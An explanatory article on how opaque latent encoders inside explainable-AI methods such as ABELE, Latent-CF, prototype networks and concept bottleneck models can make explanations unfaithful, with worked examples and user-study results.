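# Opaque encoders inside AI explanation systems, and how their explanations can mislead

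## What is a latent encoder, and where does it sit inside an explanation system?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing people why a trained model gave a particular answer. People need these methods because the most accurate models, especially deep neural networks, compute their answers from millions of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret as reasons. Engineers call such a model a black box. A bank or hospital that relies on one may want to know what drove a decision, and since May 2018 European data protection law has given people some claim to an explanation of automated decisions about them. Legal scholars disagree about how much explanation the law entitles people to, as Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) noted in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* shortly before the law took effect.

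Many explanation methods contain a neural network of their own. Often it is an encoder, which turns an image, a record or another network's internal state into a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. A method meant to explain an opaque model is therefore often partly opaque itself. Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) observed in *Explanations Go Linear* that explainers of this kind usually rely on deep encoders "without looking at the transparency of the entire process". Guidotti had himself helped to build one of the better-known examples.

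In their survey, Guidotti and colleagues described an explanation as an interface between people and a decision maker that must be both comprehensible and an accurate stand-in for the decision maker. They added that such definitions rest on an unstated assumption that the terms of an explanation need no explanation themselves. That assumption may fail when an encoder supplies the terms.

### Encoders, decoders and latent spaces

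A small image makes the vocabulary concrete. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020), in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, built an explainer called ABELE and tried it on handwritten digits. Each digit is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, so to a computer it is a list of 784 brightness values. ABELE's encoder turns those 784 values into four numbers. A second learned function, the decoder, turns the four numbers back into 784 pixels. In symbols, with f for the encoder and d for the decoder:

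z = f(x), x̃ = d(z)

Here x is the original image, z is the list of four numbers (the latent vector) and x̃ is the copy. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to make the copy as close to the original as possible. The copy is approximate because the encoder reduces the image's 784 numbers to four. The training score depends on the difference between x and x̃, and engineers don't specify that the first number in z should represent slant or the second thickness.

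The latent space is the set of all vectors that the encoder can produce, together with the distances between them. For the digits, it has four dimensions. If we move in small steps from the point for a nine to the point for a four, and have the decoder draw an image at each step, the nine gradually turns into a four. Researchers also use the term for much larger systems. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply it to the internal states of language models, where the vectors are far longer, and say that single dimensions have no straightforward counterpart in anything a person would recognise.

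Here, a latent encoder is any learned function that produces such vectors. The explained model is the network whose decisions or internal states the explanation should account for. In ABELE, these are separate systems. The explained model is a digit classifier that was already trained, and the autoencoder is added later as part of the explainer. The explanation pipeline is everything between the explained model and the person who sees the explanation, including encoders, searches, labels and the final display.

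### Faithful and plausible explanations

ABELE is a post-hoc explanation method, meaning that it queries a finished classifier from outside and builds an explanation from the outputs. Developers can instead build a model whose own workings people can follow, which they describe as inherently or intrinsically interpretable. Such models are appealing because their decision steps should themselves serve as the explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model and may be wrong about it.

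Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against accepting that argument at face value. They argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. Their example is attention, the weights a language model uses to combine the words of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several experiments cast doubt on this.

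The testing should establish whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the explained model represents or does. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, and it can have either property without the other. The 2018 survey describes a classifier that labelled an animal a wolf rather than a husky solely because there was snow in the background. A faithful explanation of that classifier would point to the snow. A picture with the muzzle and ears highlighted would seem like a better explanation to most people, but it would be false.

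The error matters most where people act on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with reasons for it. If the reasons are convincing but don't reflect how the model made the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no reasons.

People also cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches the model, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people do better work with explanations than without does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking displays, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing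 to do with how the model reached its answer.

Tests of faithfulness therefore rest on assumptions, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three of them behind the literature:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently then fails the test.
- A model gives similar answers to similar inputs if and only if its reasoning about them is similar. An explanation that changes completely when the input and the answer barely change is then suspect.
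- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Deleting the parts that an explanation marks as important should then change the decision.

The first looks too strong, since two networks can agree on every test case but compute their answers differently. Jacovi and Goldberg left open whether all three are true. They also noted that researchers mostly use the tests to produce counterexamples, which is easy because every explanation simplifies and so must be wrong somewhere. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still says that researchers can assess faithfulness only through proxies, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

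### The readable layer and the encoder beneath it

For image models that aim to be interpretable by design, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, wrote down a common scheme:

z = f(x), p = g(z), ŷ = the class with the highest score in h(p)

The latent encoder f turns the image x into a latent vector z. A second function g turns z into p, a list whose entries a person can inspect. The last function h computes a score for each possible answer from p alone, usually as a weighted sum of its entries.

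Two families of models fit the scheme and differ mainly in g. In a prototype network, g compares parts of z with stored latent vectors called prototypes, which are shown to people as patches of training images. Each entry of p is a degree of similarity. In a concept bottleneck model, g predicts named concepts, and each entry of p is the score of one concept.

Suppose a concept-based bird classifier scores an image 0.9 for "wing bars" and 0.1 for "red throat". For one species, the weights on these concepts are 2 and 3, which gives a total of 2.1. For a rival species, they are 1 and 4, which gives 1.3. The classifier picks the first species, and wing bars contributed 1.8 of its 2.1 points. This explanation is accurate for the step from the concept scores, p, to the answer, because the model used this same calculation.

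The step before, in which f and g produce the value of 0.9, can't be worked out by hand. The encoders in Baniecki and Biecek's bird experiments have between 5 and 22 million parameters. The value would look the same if the encoder had responded to the kind of branch on which birds with wing bars tend to sit. A person can therefore read p and h without learning which properties of the image f picks up. Baniecki and Biecek demonstrated this with prototype networks that name about 85 per cent of birds correctly while comparing them with pictures of cars.

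In a concept or prototype model, the decision passes through the readable layer p, so that layer is at least a real stage of the computation. In a post-hoc system, the explained model computes its answer from x without p, and the explainer separately runs x through f and g. Developers measure fidelity, the share of cases in which the readable stand-in gives the same answer as the explained model. High fidelity is useful, but it measures only whether the answers agree. The stand-in could match the explained model on every wolf in the test set by looking at the ears, even if the model relies on the snow.

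### Four places where encoders occur

The first of four uses of encoders is in counterfactual explanations, which are changed versions of an input that would have received a different decision. For one handwritten nine, ABELE's changed images suggested that the classifier would have called it a four with a gap in the upper part of its loop. To find such images, the explainer searches among latent vectors, and the decoder turns the results into images. Prototype networks use the encoder for comparison, and concept bottleneck models use it for prediction.

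An explanation system can also get its concepts post hoc, from a network's activations. An activation is the vector of numbers inside a network at a given layer and position while it processes an input. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions. A person or another model then labels each direction after looking at the inputs that trigger it most strongly.

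The newest use of latent encoders is to turn activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. One model, the verbalizer, writes a text about an activation, and the other, the reconstructor, has to recover the activation from that text. ABELE encodes an image as an unreadable vector and decodes it back into an image, whereas here the input and output are unreadable vectors and the text is in between. People can read what the verbalizer writes, but the verbalizer is itself an opaque encoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "fundamentally a black box".

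| What the encoder is for | What the person sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Generating counterfactual examples | Altered versions of the input and the decision for each | Which changes the latent space makes easy to find, and which ones the decoder cannot draw |
| Comparing with prototypes | Pairs of image patches with a similarity score | What the two patches have in common for the encoder |
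| Predicting or labelling concepts | Named concepts with scores, or labels on learned directions | Which properties of the input raised the score, and whether the name fits them |
| Turning activations into text | Sentences about the model's internal state | Which part of the activation led to which sentence, and what the verbalizer added |

### Two questions about opaque encoders

An explanation need not, in principle, inherit the opacity of the encoder that helped to produce it. People rely on plenty of instruments they could not build, provided they can check the readings. Among the readings in the table, a counterfactual image is simple to check, because anyone with access to the classifier can feed the image back in and see whether the decision changes. There is no such simple check for a similarity score. Sentences about activations fall in between. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*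 (2026), a plain-language account of the method, acknowledges that the texts sometimes contain false claims. A reader can catch an invented detail about the conversation by looking at the conversation, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify.

Attackers could also exploit the opacity, and two kinds of attack recur in the research. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a network's output or the explanation of that output. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, gives the example of a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return whatever label the attacker wants.

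A perturbation requires the attacker to control what goes into the finished model, while a backdoor requires influence over the training data or the model itself. Baniecki and Biecek assume an attacker with full access to both. An outsider would find that much access hard to get, but the company that trained the model normally has it, and may also have to produce the explanation.

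## Why can people not read a latent space?

Latent vectors are hard to read even when they are short. ABELE's encoder describes a handwritten digit with only four numbers. A nurse can read four numbers on a bedside monitor at a glance because somebody decided which would be the pulse and which the temperature. Nobody decides what each of an autoencoder's numbers will mean, and many different sets of axes lead to the same pictures.

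### Turning the axes

An encoder might describe drawings of balls with two numbers, where the first happens to be the ball's size and the second its colour, from blue to red. Zero is the average for each, so a large ball of average colour could have the latent vector (1, 0).

Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees moves the large ball to (0.71, 0.71), since the sine and cosine of 45 degrees are both about 0.71. Each number now mixes size and colour, so raising only the first number gives a ball that is both larger and bluer.

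The decoder can undo the turn before it draws anything. If R is the rotation and R⁻¹ is the rotation back, then

d(R⁻¹(R f(x))) = d(f(x))

Rotating the latent space doesn't change the pictures or the training score, called the loss, as long as the decoder reverses the rotation. The decoder needs no extra step to do this, because its first layer normally multiplies the latent vector by a matrix, and that matrix can include the reverse rotation. This works for any angle, so an encoder with readable axes is one of infinitely many with the same loss. Engineers will get readable axes only by luck unless something besides the loss favours them.

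### Why more images do not help

Researchers call a latent space disentangled if each dimension follows a single property of the input, such as size. In the 2010s they proposed several ways to learn such spaces without labels. Most were versions of the variational autoencoder, whose loss includes a penalty that pushes the latent vectors towards a chosen distribution, usually a bell curve in every dimension. The penalty alone doesn't prevent the space from being rotated so that each dimension mixes several properties, because a round cloud of points has the same shape from every angle.

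Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method of this kind can succeed on arbitrary data. Their theorem assumes that two or more statistically independent factors, z, generate the images, and that the method is given only the images. There are then infinitely many functions f that mix the factors so that changing any one of them changes every entry of f(z), while f(z) keeps the same distribution as z. The images would therefore have the same distribution whether z or f(z) generated them. Axes that are readable in one case are scrambled in the other, and the method cannot determine from the images which case is real.

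If the factors follow bell curves, f can be a simple rotation. If size and colour are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the latent vectors fill a square, and a rotation alone would be detectable because the corners would stick out. But f can first stretch each factor into a bell curve, then rotate, and then reverse the stretch, which fills the original square again. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with infinite data, so collecting more images would not help.

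The theorem is about arbitrary data, and real images may have some structure that makes the readable axes easier to find. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors were known. They used six training methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points, and scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

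The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The rest came from the random starting point, so the same program with the same settings could produce fairly readable axes on one run and scrambled ones on the next.

The researchers also could not pick out the good runs without labels. Quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to the scores. Settings that had done best on one data set and one measure were barely better than a random choice when both changed, doing at least as well in 54.9 per cent of comparisons. An engineer who trains an encoder for a new explanation system usually has no list of true factors, and so cannot tell whether the run happened to be a good one.

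### Why closeness can be arbitrary too

Rotating a latent space preserves all lengths and angles, so one could ignore the axes and treat two inputs as similar if their latent vectors lie near each other, as prototype networks do. But stretching or shrinking an axis changes the angles, and some training methods don't fix the scale of the axes either.

Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). If we shrink the second axis tenfold, these become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and their cosine rises to 0.99 / 1.01, or about 0.98. Two items that were unrelated by this measure are now very similar, but a decoder that multiplies the second number by ten will still produce the same pictures.

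*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) works out when this happens in the linear models behind many recommendation systems. Such a model gives every user and every film a vector, and predicts the user's interest in the film from the dot product of the two. For a user at (3, 2), the film at (1, 1) scores 5 and the film at (1, −1) scores 1. If we divide the second number of every film by ten and multiply the second number of every user by ten, the user moves to (3, 20) and every score stays the same, but the cosine between the two films rises from 0 to 0.98.

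Whether the rescaling is free depends on the penalty that engineers add to keep the model's numbers small:

- If the penalty applies only to the product of the two learned matrices behind the user and film vectors, any rescaling costs nothing. Steck and colleagues show that one permitted choice, in a full-sized model, makes the cosine between every two different films exactly zero.
- If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the film vectors separately, rescaling changes its size. The solution is then unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines.

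For the same reason, rescaling the latent space doesn't change the loss of an autoencoder trained only on reconstruction, as long as the decoder can reverse the rescaling. In a variational autoencoder, however, the penalty sets a scale.

Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. They trained the model with the penalty on the product, then tried three moderate rescalings, which produced vastly different maps of which items resembled each other. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of real similarity in meaning, and they judged the maps by eye. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect the problem to be as bad or worse in deep networks, because different layers often have different penalties, but they did not show this.

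*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the fault lies in how people train the vectors. Requiring every item vector to have length 1 throughout training rules out most rescalings, because they would change the lengths. Several widely used encoders are trained this way, including CLIP, which matches images with captions. Setting the lengths to 1 after training does not help, since the arbitrary scale has already affected the angles.

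This is a fair answer to the rescaling problem, although the proof needs items that point in enough different directions. With only two items, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), stretching the first axis by a factor of 1.22 and shrinking the second to 0.71 of its length keeps both vectors at length 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. In a large and varied catalogue, no such rescaling can keep every vector at length 1. The axes still have no meaning, because a sphere has no special directions. A cosine that training has fixed also need not match what a person would call similar. Steck and colleagues leave that question open even for the penalty that gives a unique answer. They suggest converting the vectors back into the original data and comparing them there instead.

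### Can people work out what a dimension does?

Even if the mathematics doesn't guarantee readable axes, a person might still learn what a dimension does by changing it and watching the result. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw a starting image, a target image and one control for each latent dimension. They had to move the controls until their image matched the target closely enough, and could skip a problem after 30 to 45 seconds. People who understood the controls should finish more often.

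The data were simple black-and-white shapes, curves made of a line plus a wave, and handwritten digits. For the shapes and curves, the researchers could build a decoder whose five controls were the true factors, such as size and horizontal position. Digits have no such list of factors, so they trained a model with labels, which gave it a separate control for choosing the digit. Fifteen online workers tried each model. All the models in the table have five latent dimensions, not counting the digit control, and the figures are the average share of problems solved.

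| Data | Plain autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | True factors or digit labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Curves | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| Digits | 38% | 40% | 73% |

The variational autoencoder helped with the artificial data but hardly at all with the digits. Even the figures for the plain autoencoder probably overstate how well people understood it. In a smaller study, ten students thought aloud while they worked on the digits. Many who couldn't make sense of the controls moved them one at a time and watched whether the match score went up. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it.

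Ross and colleagues also excluded online workers who solved none of the seven digit problems. When they increased the number of dimensions to ten, only 42 per cent of participants solved at least one problem using the plain autoencoder, compared with 88 per cent using the model with labels.

The students could also write names next to the controls. For the digit control in the five-dimensional model with labels, they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". They agreed less about the model's other controls. For one, they wrote "up", "Widthish" and "paint white". On average, only a fifth of the students could name a given dimension of the plain autoencoder.

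A test that looked easier gave misleading results. Participants saw rows of example images for one dimension and had to say whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. On the curves, with one of the two displays, they did better with the plain autoencoder (81 per cent correct) than with the true factors (65 per cent). Students in a pilot study said they had just matched pictures by eye. Research papers often show galleries of examples for each dimension, and people can evidently use them well without learning what the dimension means.

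Later studies used more realistic images. In *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), 138 people tried to recreate faces with between one and ten sliders, and more sliders made the task harder. The sliders followed the directions in which the latent vectors varied most. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes such directions as sometimes recognisable but often still entangled. Small preview images along each slider led people to act more purposefully, but did not always make clear what the slider did. Dang and colleagues found no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate.

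*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the global sliders with ones fitted to a small neighbourhood of the latent space. Fifteen students recreated pictures of wild animals with both designs, using eight dimensions in each. They were about equally accurate with both but took longer with the new design, and they found both slightly opaque. They complained that a single slider changed several features at once, and some asked for labels.

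The study also found that distance in latent space did not always match visual similarity. In several cases, an image made with the new design was further from the target in latent space than the image it was compared with, but looked more like the target to the researchers.

### What a flat map distorts

Instead of moving along the axes of a latent space, developers often view it as a scatter plot with one dot for each input. Reducing dozens or hundreds of dimensions to two must distort some distances. In three dimensions, four points can all be one metre apart, like the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on a flat sheet only three can. Ten classes that are all equally far from one another need nine dimensions, so a flat plot will wrongly show some pairs as more similar than others.

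Methods for drawing a latent space as a two-dimensional map lose different information. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the two directions in which the data vary most, so points that differ only in other directions overlap. The popular methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close rather than to preserve longer distances. Li and colleagues found that UMAP generally preserved which points were connected but often distorted how far apart they were. A wide gap between two clusters on such a map is therefore poor evidence that the encoder separates them widely.

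In *From Embeddings to Exploration*, Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen researchers with a computer science background to study image classifiers using two kinds of map. One was a t-SNE map of the classifier's outputs. The other was a map of a variational autoencoder's latent space, on which they could pick any spot and see the image the decoder produced there and the class the classifier assigned to it. When asked where the boundary between two classes lay, the eight people who used the t-SNE map last were more confident with it than with the latent-space map. Vanbrabant and colleagues attribute this to the t-SNE map's cleaner-looking clusters. Scores on the task did not differ significantly.

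The latent map caused a different error. Vanbrabant and colleagues asked sixteen participants to rank three regions by how much they would trust the classifier there. One region contained no real data. After the decoder filled it with images that the classifier labelled confidently, nine participants ranked it higher than before, and four of those nine now placed it above a region full of real examples from a single class. The same images did help participants say what would turn one class into another. Accuracy on that task rose from 63 to 90 per cent, although the sample was too small to measure an effect of that size reliably.

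### How a dimension can get a fixed meaning

Readable axes are still possible. The theorem applies when developers have only the images, and they often have other information too.

The most direct way to make a latent dimension readable is to train it with labels. The digit control in the study by Ross and colleagues had a clear meaning because the researchers had trained it on the names of the digits. Similarly, the sliders for happiness or gaze direction in photo-editing software are readable because companies engineered them to be.

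Assumptions about structure can also single out one set of axes. Suppose again that size and colour are spread evenly and independently over a square. If we turn the square by 45 degrees without stretching it, it becomes a diamond. At the diamond's left and right tips, the vertical coordinate must be close to its middle value, so the two new coordinates are not independent. Only the original axes give independent coordinates. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to recover hidden factors, if they do not follow bell curves and have been mixed only by linear operations.

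Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, applied independent component analysis (ICA) to the vectors of a text encoder. The new axes were easier to interpret, though a person still has to name them. The cosine between two texts became a sum with one term per axis, so a reader could see which shared meanings produced it. Sparse autoencoders also rely on a structural assumption, that only a few directions are active at a time, and ILLUME, an encoder that Piaggesi and colleagues designed to be readable, restricts how inputs become latent features.

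Intervening is a third kind of help. Participants in *GANravel* (2023) separated tangled directions in an image generator by hand, such as age and gender in faces. Locatello and colleagues list interacting with the data as a promising way around their theorem, along with knowing which examples share a factor and how the data change over time.

An explanation can also avoid referring to axes. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) describes a latent vector as a weighted mixture of known cases, so a doctor might read a new patient as 60 per cent one former patient and 40 per cent another. If the mixture is exact, the same weights remain valid after any rotation or rescaling, because these operations change the new vector and the known ones in the same way. But several mixtures may fit the same vector, and when none fits exactly, the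 best approximation still depends on the scale of the axes.

Bodria, Rinzivillo and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Black Box with visual exploration of Latent Space*, calculate how much each input feature contributed to a point's position in the latent space. With Titanic passenger records, for example, a user can see that changing a person's title moves their point towards a group of mostly survivors. They planned a user study but had not yet run one.

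Little is known about how well people could read the latent spaces of the encoders in current explanation systems. The slider studies tested at most ten dimensions, and Ross and colleagues suspect that a hundred would overwhelm anyone's working memory unless only a few mattered at a time. Their test also requires a decoder, so it cannot assess the encoder of an ordinary prototype network, which never turns its vectors back into images. When the encoder is separate from the model being explained, as in ABELE, even a perfectly readable axis describes only the encoder.

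## What goes wrong when an autoencoder generates the explanation?

When an autoencoder generates a counterfactual explanation, people can only see changes the decoder can produce, and the search reaches some of these much sooner than others. Both effects come from the autoencoder's training, which usually didn't involve the model being explained.

### How ABELE and Latent-CF work

ABELE explains one image at a time. Besides the encoder and decoder, it has a third network, the discriminator, which judges whether a latent vector could pass for that of a real image. Guidotti and colleagues combine the three as follows:

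1. The encoder turns the image into a latent vector, with 4 numbers for a digit, 8 for a picture of clothing and 16 for a small colour photograph.
2. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, produces many nearby latent vectors on both sides of the decision.
3. The discriminator rejects vectors that look invalid. The decoder turns the rest into images, and the explained model labels them.
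4. ABELE fits a decision tree to the latent vectors and their labels. The branch that contains the original image gives a rule, for example "if the second number is below 0.4 and the third is above 1.2, the answer is nine". Branches that lead to another answer while breaking the fewest of these conditions give the counterfactual rules.
5. ABELE draws new random latent vectors that satisfy the rules and decodes them. Images with the same answer as the original are exemplars, and images with a different answer are counter-exemplars.

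The person sees the decoded images and a heat map computed from the exemplars, but not the tree.

Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, proposed a simpler method. Write f for the encoder and d for the decoder, as before, and b(x) for the probability that the explained model gives to the target class. Latent-CF looks for a latent vector z that makes this loss small:

L(p, b(d(z)))

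Here p is the desired probability, usually 0.5, where the decision flips, and L measures the gap between the two values. The search starts at z = f(x) and moves in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

z ← z − α ∇L

The number α sets the step size. When the loss falls below a tolerance, the decoder turns z into the counterfactual. The loss contains no penalty for moving away from the original, so the result stays close only because the search starts there and stops early.

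### Why designers want an autoencoder

The same search could be run on the pixels themselves, but image classifiers respond to faint, scattered changes that mean nothing to people. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) used a direct search to change a handwritten nine into an image that the classifier confidently labelled a seven, though it still looked almost exactly like the original.

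Balasubramanian and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on images of fours and nines. The plain pixel search changed 97 per cent of the pixels on average. Latent-CF changed 30 per cent, mostly around the digit, because an autoencoder trained on digits rarely draws anything in the black border. Latent-CF took 1.4 seconds per image, compared with 0.3 for the pixel search.

Realism also matters for tabular data. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan.

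A counterfactual whose values are possible can still be a poor explanation if the classifier's answer for it is an accident. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if we can move from it to a correctly classified training example without the classifier's answer changing on the way. An unjustified one lies in an isolated pocket that contains no such example. In tests with four small data sets, between 29 and 81 per cent of cases had such pockets nearby, with the highest figure for data on reoffending.

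Laugel and colleagues then ran three existing methods on the cases where the pockets were largest. Between 63 and 100 per cent of the counterfactuals were justified, depending on the method and the data. These figures show why someone would want to keep the search close to real data, but they don't measure how well autoencoders do, because all three methods search the input features directly. ABELE extends one of the three, LORE, to latent space.

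### The encoder can discard what matters most

Suppose a lender approves an application when

x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 5

An applicant at (2, 0) scores 2, and the lender refuses. Raising x2 to 1 would be enough, since 2 + 3 = 5.

Now suppose that the explainer's autoencoder has a single latent number, z. The encoder sets z to x1 and ignores x2, and the decoder turns z into the applicant (z, 0). Every applicant it can produce has a score of exactly z, so the search has to raise z to 5. The counterfactual is (5, 0), which means raising x1 by 3 instead of x2 by 1. Because this explanation omits x2, the applicant would reasonably conclude that x1 determines the decision, even though x2 has three times the weight.

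This counterfactual passes the usual checks. The lender would approve (5, 0), and the point is realistic if plenty of approved applicants have an x2 near zero. It also passes the test by Laugel and colleagues, because a rule with one straight boundary has no isolated pockets. An ABELE-style tree with the rule "approve if z is at least 5" would agree with the lender on every decoded applicant, so its fidelity would be 100 per cent.

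Ordinary training could easily produce an autoencoder like this one. If x1 has a variance of 4, x2 has a variance of 0.25, and the two are unrelated, dropping x2 adds 0.25 to the average squared error, while dropping x1 adds 4. If the autoencoder can keep only one number, training will make it keep x1, whatever weights the lender uses.

A larger latent space does not necessarily help. Suppose an encoder keeps both features but multiplies x2 by ten, and the decoder divides it by ten again. Reconstruction is perfect, but the lender's score in latent space is z1 + 0.3·z2, so the steepest path mostly raises z1. Latent-CF would end at about (4.75, 0.08) and again advise changing almost only x1. If the encoder had stored x2 unchanged, the same search would have ended at (2.3, 0.9). Reconstruction training does not determine the scale of the latent features, and the same freedom affects cosine similarity.

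The loan experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues shows how much the choice of autoencoder can matter. They explained a classifier's decisions about 1,000 borrowers it predicted would default. On average, the counterfactuals lowered the debt-to-income ratio by 26 per cent with a plain autoencoder and raised it by 16 per cent with a variational one. The classifier and the borrowers were the same, so the difference came from the autoencoders.

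In the same experiment, Latent-CF never changed the length of a loan from 60 to 36 months. The gradient searches on the raw features never did either, so this result shouldn't be blamed on the encoder. Balasubramanian and colleagues, however, partly attribute it to a gap between the two groups in latent space.

### The decoder can change several things at once

The example could include a third feature, x3, which the lender ignores but which rises with x1 in the training data. A decoder that has learned this pattern might produce (5, 0, 5) as the counterfactual. The applicant would then see two changes, although changing x3 has no effect on the lender's decision.

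*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a classifier that detects blond hair. In its training photographs of celebrities, people with blond hair are often female and wearing heavy make-up. Explainers that follow a single direction in latent space can change the hair colour and the person's apparent gender together. A viewer then can't tell whether the classifier relies on gender, as it may well have learned to do from such photographs, or the decoder merely changed gender along with the hair.

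### The copy differs from the original before the search begins

Latent-CF starts its search from the autoencoder's copy of the input, d(f(x)), and never tests the original. If a lender's model scores an applicant 4.9 and the copy 5.1, with the cutoff between them, the search stops immediately and the difference the applicant sees is a copying error. Developers can catch this by using the explained model to classify the copy before the search begins.

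Such errors can be large. ABELE's autoencoder had a root-mean-square error of 44 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, for digits it had not seen in training. For colour photographs, the error was 20 on the training images and 45 on new ones.

The errors also affect ABELE's heat map, which shows the median difference between the original image and the exemplars at each pixel. Guidotti and colleagues interpret areas with little difference as ones that must stay the same, and areas with a large difference as ones that can vary without affecting the decision. But if the decoder always draws strokes a little too thin, the edges of the strokes will also show up as areas that can vary.

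ABELE's heat maps changed little when Guidotti and colleagues added random noise to the images. They credit the autoencoder, since engineers also use autoencoders to remove noise. This is useful, but it makes stable heat maps weak evidence that the explanations are faithful to the explained model. That model still receives the noise, so an explainer that filters it out could look stable even when the model is not.

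### Decoded patterns can fool the classifier

A decoder trained only on real images should be bad at producing the meaningless patterns that fool classifiers. That protection weakens if developers also train the decoder to change the classifier's output.

*Interpreting Machine Learning Models using Conditional Counterfactual Generation*, a master's thesis by Martinsson (2026), used an autoencoder to generate counterfactual images for a network that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. The decoder received the latent vector and a requested classifier output. Part of the training rewarded accurate copies of the original X-ray, and part rewarded images for which the classifier gave the requested output.

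By the second measure, the method worked almost perfectly, as the requested values accounted for 99.3 per cent of the variation in the classifier's outputs. But the decoder drew artificial patterns instead of adding or removing the pale area at the base of the lungs that doctors would look for. These patterns were so similar across X-rays that they remained visible in an average over 1,000 images. The copying error was more than twice that of an ordinary autoencoder.

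Without the second part of the training, the decoder produced the same image whether Martinsson asked for a healthy or a diseased result. Neither reweighting the two parts nor adding a penalty for visible differences removed the patterns. He had more success training another model in the latent space of a separate autoencoder, though he claims only a certain degree of interpretability for it. He also stopped some of the training early for lack of time.

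These patterns are faithful in the narrow sense that the classifier responds to them, but they don't show what it responds to in ordinary X-rays. No one intended these explanations to mislead, but people can also falsify counterfactual explanations deliberately.

Some of the risk remains even when the classifier is kept out of the decoder's training. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a classifier's answers can also vary erratically among realistic images. A search for the smallest realistic change may find one of these irregularities instead of a feature that the classifier generally uses. Their method therefore uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to guide the search, and the original classifier to check whether the decision has flipped.

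### Nobody can read the rules in latent space

Because ABELE's latent numbers have no known meaning, users have to rely on example images instead of the tree's rules. In their published examples, Guidotti and colleagues show three exemplars and two counter-exemplars for each image. They base their conclusion about the gap in the nine's loop on these few images. Another viewer might notice the slant or thickness of the line instead, and no one could use the rule to determine who was right.

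The rules also depend on the direction of the latent axes, since a decision tree splits on one number at a time. Rotating the latent space may lead ABELE to fit a different tree, even if every image stays the same. ABELE may then choose different counter-exemplars, because it looks for rules that break the fewest conditions.

Guidotti and colleagues tested ABELE's images with a simple program rather than with people. The program labels a new image by finding the most similar example. With up to four examples, ABELE's images worked better than real images chosen by two standard methods. With more examples, one of those methods did better. This suggests that ABELE's images represent their classes well, but it doesn't show whether a person would infer the right rule from them.

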